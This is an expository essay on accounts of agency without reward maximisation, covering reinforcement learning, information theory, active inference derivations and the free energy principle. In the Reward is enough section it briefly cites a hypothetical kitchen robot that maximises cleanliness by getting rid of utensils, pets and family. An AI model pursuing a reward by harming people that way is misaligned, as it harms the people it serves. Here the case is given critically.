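# Agency without reward maximisation: physical and information-theoretic accounts

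## What agency and reward mean, and what is being asked

Agency is the capacity of a system to steer what happens towards a goal. A bacterium swimming towards food seems to have it, and a rock rolling down a hill seems not to. Economics and reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error, provide the usual way to make this idea exact. They describe an agent as something that maximises a number, called utility in economics and reward in reinforcement learning. Some physicists, biologists and neuroscientists have tried to do without that assumption. They start from physical facts about how living things act on their surroundings, from the control or variety in what an agent can do, from the information it needs to stay alive, or from the way it keeps itself going. Whether any of these attempts succeeds depends a good deal on what "without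 reward" means.

### The agent and its environment

In reinforcement learning, an agent selects an action at each step. One step later, the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a number, the reward signal. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. If the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, the setup is a Markov decision process (MDP).

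*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the example of a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, go back to base and recharge. Searching finds more cans than waiting but drains the battery. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it.

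The agent acts so as to maximise the expected discounted return,

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

where R is the reward at each step and γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they lie. A reward of 1 at every step for ever comes to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

Suppose that searching brings in an average of 2 cans a step and waiting brings in 1. A search begun on a high battery leaves it low half the time, and one begun on a low battery drains it completely 40% of the time. Searching on a low battery then has an expected immediate reward of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0, so the choice at low battery is between waiting and recharging. If the discount rate γ is 0.9, a robot that starts on a low battery and always waits has an expected return of 10, while one that recharges when low and searches when high has an expected return of 12.4. If γ is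 0.5, the returns are 2 and 1.6, so waiting is better. Only the discount rate, which somebody has to choose, differs between the two cases, so it is as much a part of the robot's goal as the cans are.

Suppose that the robot cannot read its charge and has only a warning lamp, which is right 80 per cent of the time. The process becomes a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. The state still governs what happens next, but the agent receives only an observation. The agent does better if it acts on its whole history of observations and actions than if it acts on the latest observation alone.

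### Entropy, mutual information and divergence

Most accounts that give up reward put quantities from information theory in its place. The same robot will do to illustrate them.

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is, in bits: H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A battery whose charge is equally likely to be high or low has an entropy of 1 bit. If the charge is high nine times in ten, the entropy is 0.47 bits.

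Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces the entropy of another, on average: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the average entropy left in X once one knows Y. If the battery's charge has 1 bit of entropy at first, seeing the 80-per-cent lamp leaves 0.72 bits, so the lamp carries 0.28 bits of information about the charge.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another: D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]. If a plan will leave the battery high half the time, and the preferred proportion is nine times in ten, the divergence of the predicted distribution from the preferred one is 0.74 bits. It is zero only when the two agree, and the order matters: swap them and the answer is 0.53. (Many authors use natural logarithms, which changes the unit and nothing else.)

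Entropy and mutual information can be calculated from probabilities alone, without classing any outcome as good or bad. This is much of their appeal to anyone who wants to explain agency without reward. The divergence in the example also required a preferred distribution, which the mathematics did not supply.

### A test of agency

None of this settles what makes something an agent. In an MDP, the agent is whatever selects the actions. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) criticise their field for having a standard mathematical model of an environment (the MDP and its variants) but none of an agent.

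In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) set three conditions for agency. An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings, be an active source of its interactions with them, and regulate those interactions according to some norm. The paper supports these conditions largely with cases that fail to meet them. A gas in a container has no boundary of its own. A cell undergoing passive osmosis has a boundary but is not doing anything. A kitten kept warm by its mother benefits by its own standards, but the mother does the work. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from that person's body but follow no norm. A bacterium that swims toward higher concentrations of the food its metabolism needs meets all three conditions.

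Barandiaran and colleagues judge whether a system is an active source by asking whether it can change how it is coupled with its environment. The system need not supply the energy. A gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with slight movements of its wings. A diver and someone who falls off the same cliff go through nearly the same physics on the way down, but the diver changed the coupling by jumping.

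*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) splits the last condition in two to make a four-part test. A system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them.

Abel and colleagues use a thermostat as their running example. It switches a heater on below 20 degrees and off above. If the boundary is drawn round its casing, the switching happens inside, so the thermostat is the source of the action, although one could also hold that the cold room caused it. It has a goal, 20 degrees, and its action varies with the temperature in a way that serves that goal. So it qualifies as an agent, if one accepts that it is the source of the action. A broken thermostat whose output is the same whatever the room is like seems to fail on adaptation, but they point out that one can still credit even that device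 with a goal. They conclude that a verdict of agency always depends on choices an observer has made beforehand.

By the older, stricter standard, the working thermostat fails too. Barandiaran and colleagues require the norm to come from the system itself, not from a designer or observer. Whoever turned the dial chose the 20 degrees, and the thermostat is not harmed if the room freezes. The four-part wording requires a goal but does not specify whose it must be.

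### Why look for an account without reward

In reinforcement learning, the designer usually sets the goal. Sutton and Barto call the reward signal "your way of communicating to the agent what you want achieved". They place the calculation of reward outside the agent, even when it happens inside the robot's own body, because reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. This is sensible engineering, but it doesn't explain how a system comes to have a goal, which we would want a theory of agency to do.

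The source of reward is harder to explain in animals than in learning algorithms. Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, call this difficulty the reward paradox. In a video game, the program awards points, and a learning algorithm receives them through a separate channel. Nothing in a forest awards points, and animals don't obviously have a separate channel for reward. The taste of an apple is just another sensation, and the animal has to work out what it is worth.

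One reply is that the reward function is a product of evolution. Juechems and Summerfield accept that there are dedicated mechanisms for needs such as hunger and fatigue. But the value of something also changes with moods and convictions. A hamburger has little value to a committed vegetarian, and the standard formalism would have to treat that moral conviction as part of the vegetarian's environment, which is odd.

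Their own proposal starts from setpoints, which are desired internal states such as a certain level of hydration. An action is rewarding to the extent that it brings the animal's present state closer to its setpoints. For a thirsty monkey working for water in a laboratory, this is equivalent to the volume of water, which the experimenter would have recorded as the reward anyway. The two measures differ as the monkey drinks its fill, but the experiment has usually ended by then.

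So reward can come from need, without an outside scorer. But reward then depends on the setpoint, whose origin also needs explaining. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people form new setpoints as they learn, for financial security or moral worth as well as for water. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, objects to such views that learning a new ultimate goal requires something to learn towards, which is what an ultimate goal was supposed to provide. This regress is a problem for acquired goals, but not for innate setpoints such as body temperature, which evolution or the need to stay alive might explain.

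### The case that reward is enough

Many researchers see no need to replace reward. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. A squirrel that minimises hunger has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to bury them, remember where they are and mislead other squirrels about their location. Perception, motor control, planning, memory and social intelligence all follow from this one simple goal because the squirrel's world is complicated. The choice of goal hardly matters. An agent that earned +1 for every round pebble it collected might end up studying tides, persuading people to help and founding a company.

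This is a stronger claim than the reward hypothesis in Sutton and Barto, which says that any goal can be expressed as the maximisation of a summed reward (and which holds only under certain formal conditions). Silver and colleagues grant that one can encode any behaviour by picking a reward to fit it, but the evidence they rely on is that agents develop abilities nobody rewarded. AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a signal of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss at the end of each game, found new opening sequences, although earlier research had treated openings as a separate problem. They also argue that reward helps explain why abilities exist, since knowing that an animal must avoid being eaten explains why it can tell crocodiles from logs. The main alternative is that organisms minimise surprise. Silver and colleagues argue that an organism that did only this might show several natural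 abilities, but one could not direct it to an arbitrary goal such as checkmate.

Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, criticises the paper's best-known example, a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness, on the grounds that it could do very well by getting rid of the utensils, the pets and the family. Glukhov admits that the missing constraints can be written into the reward, but only by an intelligent human. This seems right, but it leaves most of the original thesis intact, because Silver and colleagues are concerned with what follows once there is a reward in a rich environment. They expressly decline to discuss the nature of the agent, and they discuss the origin of reward only briefly. They say that reproductive success is one possible reward signal, and that natural selection has equipped animals with further, internal signals that serve it.

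That last step is mistaken because it treats fitness as a signal. Fitness is a quantity that biologists calculate and that selection tends to increase. This makes it an objective, in the sense of something a system is described as maximising, but no squirrel receives its reproductive success as a number at each moment.

### Three claims

"Agency without reward" can mean at least three things.

1. *No reward signal.* The system does not receive a number at each step that it acts so as to accumulate.
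2. *No objective.* The system does not maximise or minimise any quantity, whether or not it receives that quantity as a signal.
3. *Goals explained.* The account derives the system's goals from something else, and does not take them as given.

An account can deliver one of these without the others. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) seek a way to think of agency "beyond reward maximisation", and their agents receive no reward signal. Yet they say they have formulated agency as optimising an objective. The lower the score of a course of action, the more likely the agent is to take it. Conversely, a squirrel that learns from pleasure and hunger may well have a reward signal and an objective, and a biologist may still be able to explain where both came from.

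Standard reinforcement learning uses one number, the reward, as both the learning signal and the objective, which makes the two easy to confuse. When a mouse hears a sound and then finds cheese, the reward corrects its estimate of what the sound is worth, and reward is also what the mouse is supposed to be trying to get. De Font-Reaulx argues that in natural agents the signal and the objective are different, and that the signal is only evidence about what the agent values. *Math for AI safety* (2026) makes a similar distinction for machines, treating the claim that a system trained on a reward will adopt it as its own goal as an assumption rather than a fact. Finding or failing to find a reward signal does not establish what a system pursues.

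Anything can be described as maximising something, so the claim that there is no objective needs some care. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) notes that if the utility function is a constant, every variable in a causal model counts as a rational agent, because every choice is then as good as every other. Such a description fits any behaviour, so it does not help predict what the system will do. The claim must therefore be that the account specifies what the system will do without using an objective, even if some objective would fit. The thermostat is hard to classify by this test. Its mechanism closes a switch below 20 degrees without comparing scores, but "it keeps the gap between the room and 20 degrees small" is a compact description that predicts the switching fairly well.

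Explaining goals is the most demanding of the three. An account can seem to explain a goal when it has only moved it somewhere less obvious, such as a setpoint, a preferred distribution, or a decision to count survival as what matters. A practical check is to find that ingredient and change it. The theorist has supplied the goal if the system then pursues something else and nothing in the account determines which version is right.

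## Deriving an agent's choices from the assumption that it responds deterministically

Active inference is a framework from neuroscience that treats perception, planning and action as kinds of probabilistic inference. An agent built on it compares the future it predicts under each course of action with a future it prefers. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa and colleagues argue that any behaviour fits this description if it meets a few assumptions about how large living things interact with the world. The proof is short and uses only the rules of conditional probability, so readers can follow each step and see where the preferences come in.

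### The assumptions

The agent and its environment together form a stochastic process, a set of variables that change over time partly by chance. Da Costa and colleagues divide these variables into three groups. External variables make up the environment. Observable variables belong to the agent, which sees them but cannot directly control them. Autonomous variables are those the agent both sees and directly controls. *Geometric Methods for Sampling, Optimisation, Inference and Adaptive Agents* (2022), which contains an earlier version of the derivation, gives the surfaces of the eyes and skin as an example of observable variables, and the muscles and nervous system as an example of autonomous ones.

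In the formulas below, s is the path of the external variables, o is the path of the observations, and a is the path of the agent's actions from now on. The agent's history, h, is everything it has observed and done so far. For the can-collecting robot, s might be the movements of people and cans around the office, o might be what its camera records, and a might be what its wheels and gripper do.

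The second assumption is that the agent is precise, meaning that the path of its environment fully determines its observations and actions. The environment itself can have any amount of randomness. If you knew everything that would happen in the office tomorrow, you could work out everything the robot would see and do.

The third assumption is that the possible paths are countable, so that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on and give each its own probability. Da Costa and colleagues suggest this holds when time is countable and there are finitely many states. The number of time steps must also be finite, because even infinite sequences of heads and tails are too numerous to number this way. The proof does not cover the equations a physicist would write for an animal's movements, which use continuous time and a continuum of states. Da Costa and colleagues presume that a limiting argument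 would extend the proof to them, and leave this for future work. The extension would need some care because, where action paths form a continuum, each exact path normally has a probability of zero, which makes its improbability, −ln P, infinite.

### The derivation

The aim is to find an expression for −ln P(a | h), which measures how improbable an action path is given the agent's history. It is zero for a path that is certain and grows as the path becomes less likely. Its unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

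By the definition of conditional probability, P(a | h) is P(s, o, a | h) divided by P(s, o | a, h). This is true for every s and o that can occur together with a, so it is also true on average:

−ln P(a | h) = E[ ln P(s, o | a, h) − ln P(s, o, a | h) ]

Here E is the average over external and observation paths, weighted by how probable they are given a and h. The next step breaks each joint probability into two factors and regroups them:

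−ln P(a | h) = E[ ln P(s | a, h) − ln P(s, o | h) ] + E[ ln P(o | s, a, h) − ln P(a | s, o, h) ]

So far this holds for any process whatever. The assumption of a precise agent comes in through a lemma, which removes the second average. If the external path fixes the observations, then the observations that go with s have a probability of 1 once s is known. The same is true of the actions. The average runs only over paths that can occur together, so both logarithms are ln 1, which is zero. What remains is

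−ln P(a | h) = E[ ln P(s | a, h) − ln P(s, o | h) ]

and the right-hand side is the expected free energy.

The lemma needs the assumption that the agent responds deterministically. For example, an agent might turn left or right on the toss of an internal fair coin. Its turns don't affect its surroundings, and its surroundings determine what it observes. Each turn has a probability of a half, so −ln P(a | h) is 0.69 for both. But the surroundings are the same on average whichever way it turns, so the expected free energy is zero for both. Without the second average, the formula would give each turn a probability of 1.

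The last step splits P(s, o | h) into P(s | h) and P(o | s, h):

−ln P(a | h) = D( P(s | a, h) ‖ P(s | h) ) + E[ −ln P(o | s, h) ]

The first term is the risk, a Kullback-Leibler divergence between the external paths predicted under the action and the external paths in general. The second is the ambiguity, the expected uncertainty about observations once the external path is known. *Geometric Methods for Sampling, Optimisation, Inference and Adaptive Agents* illustrates ambiguity with someone who has lost their keys at night and looks first under the streetlight, where they can tell whether the keys are there.

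Da Costa and colleagues call P(s, o | h) the agent's preferences and P(s, o | a, h) its predictions. These names are an interpretation, since both come from the same probability distribution and differ only in that the predictions are also conditioned on what the agent will do.

### An example with four paths

Suppose the environment can take four paths, with probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. The agent does L on the first two and R on the other two, so it does L with probability 0.6 and R with probability 0.4.

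| External path | Action | Probability | Given L | Given R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L | 0.4 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 2 | L | 0.2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | R | 0.3 | 0 | 3/4 |
| 4 | R | 0.1 | 0 | 1/4 |

The risk of L is the average logarithm of the ratio between the column for L and the column of overall probabilities, which serves as the preferences. The ratio is (2/3)/0.4 on path 1 and (1/3)/0.2 on path 2, and both equal 1/0.6. The risk is therefore ln(1/0.6) = 0.51 nats, which is exactly −ln P(L). For R, both ratios are 1/0.4, so the risk is 0.92 nats, or −ln P(R).

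The ratios agree because learning that the agent does L eliminates the paths on which it does R and scales up the probabilities of the rest by the same factor, 1/P(L). The same happens whenever one learns that some event has occurred, whether or not an agent is involved. For example, the risk, in this sense, of a die coming up even is ln 2.

In the example, the agent "prefers" the paths that go with L because those paths happen most often, and usually along with L. Its preferences are an average of the outcomes of L and R, weighted by how often it does each. If the four probabilities were 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the agent would do R 70% of the time, its preferences would shift towards the last two paths, and R would have the lower risk. The formula holds for every set of probabilities, so it gives no basis for favouring one set over another. In the original example the agent still does R 40%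 of the time, so it does not minimise expected free energy in the sense of always taking the action with the lowest score.

The example left out ambiguity because a precise agent has none. Its observations are a function of the external path, so knowing the path leaves no uncertainty about them. This is one of the two facts the lemma depends on. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) derives a version of the same result for what it calls conservative particles, and describes the ambiguity term as redundant there.

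The typical course of events can arguably be called a preference. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, point out that the states in which a thing is most often found are characteristic of it. A fish is nearly always in water, and it seems right to say that it prefers water, but we say so largely because a fish on the bank struggles to get back. Da Costa (2024), in *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, relies on something like this in a separate argument, in which a system returns to its usual states after a disturbance. The derivation above does not assume that the system returns.

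### Extrinsic and intrinsic value

Da Costa and colleagues also rearrange the formula to connect it with reward and curiosity:

−ln P(a | h) ≥ −E[ ln P(o | h) ] − E[ D( P(s | o, a, h) ‖ P(s | a, h) ) ]

The average E[ln P(o | h)] is the extrinsic value of the action path. It is high when the expected observations are probable under the preferences, and it takes the place of expected reward. The other average is the intrinsic value, or expected information gain, which measures how much the observations would change one's estimate of the external path. The inequality sets an upper bound on the probability of an action path, so a path must be improbable if the sum of its two values is low.

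A high total does not make it probable, though. To reach the inequality, Da Costa and colleagues drop a term that is never negative,

E[ D( P(s | o, a, h) ‖ P(s | o, h) ) ]

and this can be large. In the four-path example, suppose that the agent sees a flash on path 4 and nothing on the others. L then has an extrinsic value of −0.11 and no intrinsic value, because there is never a flash under L and so nothing to learn. R has an extrinsic value of −0.65 and an intrinsic value of 0.56, a total of −0.09. So R has the higher total, although the agent does L more often.

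An agent like this is peculiar because it responds to differences in its surroundings that it cannot observe. When the observations determine the agent's actions, the dropped term is zero and the two sides are equal. This is the case in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, so its result is an equation. The action path with the highest total value is guaranteed to be the most probable only when the observations determine the actions.

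### Thermostats and rocks

The thermostat from the last section meets the assumptions. The external path is the weather and the room temperature, the observation is the sensor reading, and the action is the switch position. The temperature over an evening determines both the sensor reading and the switch position.

Suppose the thermostat is set to 20 degrees, but the heater is too weak to bring the room above 15 all winter. The preference distribution will then lie at 15 degrees and below, because the room never gets warmer. Leaving the heater on all evening is certain to happen, so its risk is zero. The derived preferences give no weight to 20 degrees, which most people would call the thermostat's goal. A broken thermostat whose output never changes also has a risk of zero, since its output has a probability of 1, so the formula cannot distinguish it from the working one.

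A rolling rock also qualifies. The slope, the wind and anything that hits the rock are external, the forces on its surface can serve as observations, and its own motion can serve as the autonomous variable. A rock does not see or control anything, but the proof requires only that the variables be divided into these three groups. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* sets apart "inert" things, which cannot influence their surroundings, but a rolling rock is not inert, because it can move other stones it hits.

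None of this is surprising given why people are supposed to be precise agents. *Geometric Methods for Sampling, Optimisation, Inference and Adaptive Agents* distinguishes people from small particles on the grounds that people obey classical rather than statistical mechanics. Friston and colleagues similarly describe precise particles as subject to the classical laws of nature. Random molecular jolts push a small particle about, but they average out over a large body. They also average out over a boulder, so this criterion separates people from specks of dust but not from large inanimate objects.

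Friston and colleagues suggest that precise particles "may be" the kind we associate with living systems. When random fluctuations are small, motion tends to be cyclical, and living things are full of cycles, such as brain rhythms, breathing, and sleep and waking. The cautious wording seems right, because lifeless things such as the Moon also move in cycles.

### Does classical mechanics make an agent precise?

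Even for a large body, classical mechanics is not enough to satisfy the definition of a precise agent. The definition mentions only the agent's surroundings, but in classical mechanics a body's motion depends on its own starting state as well as the forces on it. For example, two alarm clocks on the same shelf, one set for six and the other for seven, have the same surroundings all night but ring at different times. The equations that *Geometric Methods for Sampling, Optimisation, Inference and Adaptive Agents* gives as an example of a precise agent have the same gap. They specify the rate at which the agent's state changes, so they do not determine its path without a starting value.

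Conditioning on the agent's history, h, can close the gap, and every probability in the derivation already depends on h. If h includes the alarm's setting, then s and h together determine when the clock rings, and the lemma still holds under this weaker assumption. Friston and colleagues state the same condition when they say that precise particles respond predictably "given their initial states and the history of external influences".

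For this to work, h has to contain everything inside the agent that affects what it will do. That is reasonable if the autonomous variables include the whole nervous system, but not if h lists only what the agent has observed and how it has moved. Such a list can omit internal settings that affect the agent's next action, just as a record of when each clock rang in the past omits the time it is set to ring tomorrow.

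If the history includes the agent's complete present state, and the agent responds to its surroundings only through what it observes, then in discrete time its next action has a probability of 1. For example, a thermostat that has just registered 18 degrees will switch the heater on. Longer action paths can still be more or less probable, but only because the history does not determine future changes in the surroundings, such as the weather. On this reading, the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for L and R describe uncertainty about the agent's surroundings, not about how it will respond to them.

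Animals may also be too noisy for the assumption to hold. Friston and colleagues argue that the noise in neurons averages out over populations of thousands, and that the brain's electrical responses, averaged over several trials, are stable and reproducible. But an average can be reproducible even if the individual trials all differ, and an animal has to act on individual trials. Small fluctuations can also grow where the dynamics are chaotic, and Friston and colleagues themselves associate chaos with the low-noise regime. The food-seeking bacterium, a standard example of a minimal agent, is a particularly hard case because it is small enough for molecular noise to affect when it turns.

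A modeller can always remove the noise from an agent by treating the source of the noise as part of the environment. Da Costa and colleagues require the description of the external variables to be detailed enough to make the agent deterministic. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* likewise suggests treating fluctuations in a thing's senses as fast external variables. By the same reasoning, the coin inside the coin-tossing agent can count as part of its environment, which makes the agent precise. But if a modeller can always satisfy the assumption this way, we learn very little about living things from the fact that they satisfy it.

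### From the formula to an algorithm

In section 4 of their paper, Da Costa and colleagues turn the formula into a method for building agents. A modeller writes down a prediction model, which gives the probability of external and observation paths under each sequence of actions, and a preference model, which gives the paths the agent should prefer. At each step, the program updates the preferences given what has happened so far. It then predicts what each possible sequence of future actions would lead to and calculates the sequence's expected free energy. It assigns higher probabilities to sequences with lower expected free energy and carries out the most probable next action.

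The modeller can now choose the preferences, whereas in the derivation they had to equal the average of the predictions, weighted by how often the agent takes each action. Da Costa and colleagues note that the two models are really one distribution, and ask that they agree on what they share, such as how observations depend on external states. Beyond that, the modeller may specify the preferences independently, in which case the score is not guaranteed to equal −ln P(a | h).

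In the four-path example, the preferences could instead be set to 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, with the predictions for L and R unchanged. The risk of L then rises to 1.67 nats and that of R falls to 0.35, so the agent chooses R. Converting these risks back into probabilities gives 0.19 for L and 0.70 for R, which add up to 0.89 although L and R are the only options. They can be rescaled to 0.21 and 0.79, but an agent that acted with those probabilities would bring about the four paths with probabilities of 0.14, 0.07, 0.59 and 0.20, which differ from its preferences. The preferences in the derivation matched what happened by definition, whereas these are a target that the agent may miss, which is closer to what we ordinarily mean by a preference.

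The modeller also has to choose the agent's preferences, because the physical assumptions do not determine which ones are right. In the paper's maze simulation, the preferences are scores for places where the agent gains or loses money. Other work on active inference makes this choice explicit. *EcoNet* (2025), which applies the method to household energy use, replaces the predicted distribution of outcomes with one that depends on a vector of preferences. *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (2026) measures risk against a "goal prior". *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) uses a preferred distribution over observations and leaves the derivation of expected free energy outside its scope.

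*Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) has the closest thing to the derived preferences. During a period called the "wandering phase", the agents' preferences are their own model of the world averaged over actions.

The predictions also change meaning between the derivation and the algorithm. Suppose someone will take an umbrella tomorrow if the morning is cloudy, and cloudy mornings usually bring rain. In the derivation, the paths predicted under "takes the umbrella" are mostly rainy, because taking it is evidence of clouds. In the algorithm, the prediction model is normally a POMDP, which describes the effects of an action, as planning requires. Taking an umbrella has no effect on the weather, so this model doesn't make rain more likely under that action. The formula looks the same in both cases, but its inputs can differ.

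Ambiguity, which was always zero in the derivation, can now affect the choice. The robot's 80-per-cent warning lamp is uncertain even when the battery's charge is known, which contributes 0.50 nats of ambiguity. Other things being equal, the robot will prefer actions that give a more reliable reading. But in its model, observations are no longer a function of the state, which breaks the assumption used to derive the formula. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* explains that applications keep the ambiguity term so that the agent will seek out unambiguous situations, and so behave as a conservative particle would. This is a good reason for a designer to include the term, but the term does not follow from the mechanics.

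Friston and colleagues compare the free energy principle, the wider theory behind active inference, to the principle of least action in physics. The principle of least action provides what is needed to simulate a particular throw of a ball, but not instructions for throwing one. Likewise, they say, simulating a particular creature requires a specific model of it, and observation could refute only that model, not the principle. The comparison is fair, but a physicist can measure the ball's mass and the strength of gravity before anyone throws it, whereas the derived preferences already contain the behaviour they are meant to explain, and the algorithm's preferences have to come from somewhere else.

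## How the free energy principle separates an agent from its surroundings

The derivation in the last section began with variables already sorted into an agent and an environment. Proponents of the free energy principle try to justify a particular way of sorting them. Friston and colleagues start from things that exist, in the sense that they keep returning to characteristic states, and work out what such things must do. Theories in biology often go the other way, starting from what things must do in order to exist. Friston and colleagues define a thing statistically, as something with a boundary called the Markov blanket. Once we know the state of the blanket, knowing the inside does not help us predict the outside.

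### Four kinds of state

*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* divides the states of a system into four groups and uses a single cell as its example. The external states belong to the fluid around the cell. The sensory states are those of its surface, and the active states are those of the actin filaments beneath the surface, which change the cell's shape. Everything further in is internal. Each group changes at a rate that depends on some of the groups and not on others:

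d(external)/dt = f₁(external, sensory, active) + noise

d(sensory)/dt = f₂(external, sensory, active) + noise

d(active)/dt = f₃(sensory, active, internal) + noise

d(internal)/dt = f₄(sensory, active, internal) + noise

The sensory and active states together form the blanket. Sugar in the fluid can affect the cell's chemistry only by first affecting its surface, and the chemistry can affect the fluid only by first affecting the filaments. A real cell breaks these rules to some extent. Its internal states influence its sensory states when it makes its own surface receptors, and warmth from outside reaches the filaments directly. Anyone who applies the equations has to judge that such influences are small enough to ignore.

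The noise in each equation is independent of the noise in the others, so the probability of a whole course of events is a product of four factors, one for each equation. No factor contains both internal and external states, so if we fix the path of the blanket, the product splits into a part that involves only the outside and a part that involves only the inside. The two are then independent given the blanket, provided that their starting states were not correlated other than through the blanket. If we don't fix the blanket's path, they are not independent. If they were, the cell and the fluid would be two separate systems.

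### How the inside encodes the outside

For each path of the blanket, there is a most likely internal path and a probability distribution over external paths. If different blanket paths always have different most likely internal paths, we can treat each of those internal paths as representing the corresponding distribution over external paths. Proponents call that distribution a belief, in the technical, Bayesian sense.

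A small example illustrates this with single states in place of paths. Suppose the fluid is either rich or poor in sugar, the cell's receptors are either bound or free, and the level of an enzyme inside the cell is either high or low. The receptors are bound 40% of the time. When they are bound, the fluid is 90% likely to be rich and the enzyme is 80% likely to be high. When they are free, the fluid is only 20% likely to be rich and the enzyme is usually low. A high enzyme level then encodes the belief that the fluid is 90% likely to be rich, and a low level the belief that it is 20% likely to be.

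Variational free energy measures how badly the internal state fits the blanket:

F = D( q ‖ P(external | blanket) ) − ln P(blanket, internal)

Here q is the distribution that the internal state encodes. The first term is the divergence of q from the correct distribution, and the second is the surprise, which measures how improbable the cell's state is. When the receptors are bound and the enzyme is high, the divergence is zero and the surprise is 1.14 nats, so F is 1.14. If the enzyme is low, the divergence is 1.36 and the surprise is 2.53, so F is 3.89.

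The central lemma of *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* is that the most likely internal path minimises variational free energy. The example shows why this must be true. When the receptors are bound, a high enzyme level has the lower surprise because it is more common, and the lower divergence because we chose it to represent the distribution that goes with bound receptors. If the enzyme had usually been low when the receptors were bound, we would have chosen the low level to represent sugar, and the typical cell would still have been right. A cell can therefore encode the wrong belief only when it is in an untypical state. Friston and colleagues themselves describe the principle as "(almost) tautological".

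This is one reason to say only that the cell looks as if it is inferring what is outside. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* gives another. Internal states lie behind the blanket, so an observer can measure only the blanket and cannot establish whether inference explains what happens inside or merely describes it. This limit follows from how the model defines its states, but it is less convincing for real cells, since biologists measure their insides all the time. Even measuring the enzyme would not settle the matter, though, because it would show only that the enzyme level varies with the sugar level, which a chemist could explain without mentioning beliefs.

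### Kinds of particle

The same paper calls anything with this structure a particle, whatever its size, and sorts particles by three distinctions.

Unlike an active particle, an inert particle has no active states. Its inside can still track the outside, following the equations of a Bayesian filter, the kind of algorithm engineers use to estimate a vehicle's position from noisy readings. But the inside has no observable effects, so no observer could check whether it tracks the outside. The paper's example is the interior of a black hole.

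Random fluctuations affect dissipative particles but not conservative ones, which are the "precise agents" of the last section. In a conservative particle, both the active and internal states follow the path of lowest free energy. The particle's actions reduce the gap between what it senses and what its internal states predict, much as noise-cancelling headphones do.

The remaining distinction is whether active states appear in the fourth equation. In an ordinary particle they do, so actions affect the inside directly. Strange particles are conservative particles in which they do not, so an action affects the inside only after changing something that the particle senses.

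This difference in wiring determines what the beliefs are about. A particle's beliefs are about the states that affect its inside only through other states. An ordinary particle's actions affect its inside directly, so they are part of what it infers from. A strange particle's actions affect its inside only through its sensations, so it has to infer them along with everything in the environment. A fish of this kind would encode something more like "a current happens to be carrying me to food" than "I am swimming towards food", and its muscles would then make this come true.

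In one simulation, the modellers made a strange particle expect that a series of points would attract its finger one after another. Its internal states predicted how the arm should feel, its active states moved the joints to match, and the result looked like handwriting. One internal variable responded to downstrokes but not upstrokes, both when the simulated agent wrote and when it only saw the movement. The modellers compare this response to that of mirror neurons. However, the letters came from the sequence of points, which the modellers had specified.

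The paper suggests that strange particles "may be apt" for describing agents, but the thermostat also seems to be a strange particle. Closing its switch affects the sensing strip only by warming the room, so if the strip's bending counts as the internal state, it encodes a belief about whether the heater is on. Whether a particle is strange depends on whether its actions directly affect its internal states, not on how complex it is, and in many simple devices they don't.

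### Whether the wiring produces a blanket

Independence between whole paths does not guarantee independence at a single moment. Earlier versions of the principle dealt with single moments, and described a system by its steady state, the distribution of states found by sampling it at random times over a long period. Friston's 2013 version treated the pattern of influences in the four equations as sufficient for a Markov blanket.

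*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) showed that a system does not necessarily have a Markov blanket just because its inside and outside influence each other only through its boundary. A Markov blanket requires the inside and outside to be statistically independent given the boundary's present state. Suppose that a cell drifts into sugary fluid. Its receptors respond, its chemistry changes, and the receptors then return to their resting level. The fluid is still sugary and the chemistry is still altered, so inside and outside are correlated even among cells whose receptors are all at rest. The history of the receptors would account for the correlation, but their present state does not.

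Biehl and colleagues' example has one external, one sensory, one active and one internal variable, governed by linear equations. The external and internal variables do not influence each other directly, but they still have a correlation of about 0.15 when the sensory and active variables are fixed. Biehl and colleagues also constructed a system in which the internal and external variables do influence each other directly but the blanket is exact.

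Biehl and colleagues found another gap in the step from having a blanket to having beliefs. In the 2013 argument, the internal state encodes a belief, and the argument requires the divergence between this belief and the correct distribution to stay constant as the internal state changes. Friston concluded that the divergence was zero, its minimum. But a constant divergence need not be zero, and Biehl and colleagues gave an example in which it can be arbitrarily large.

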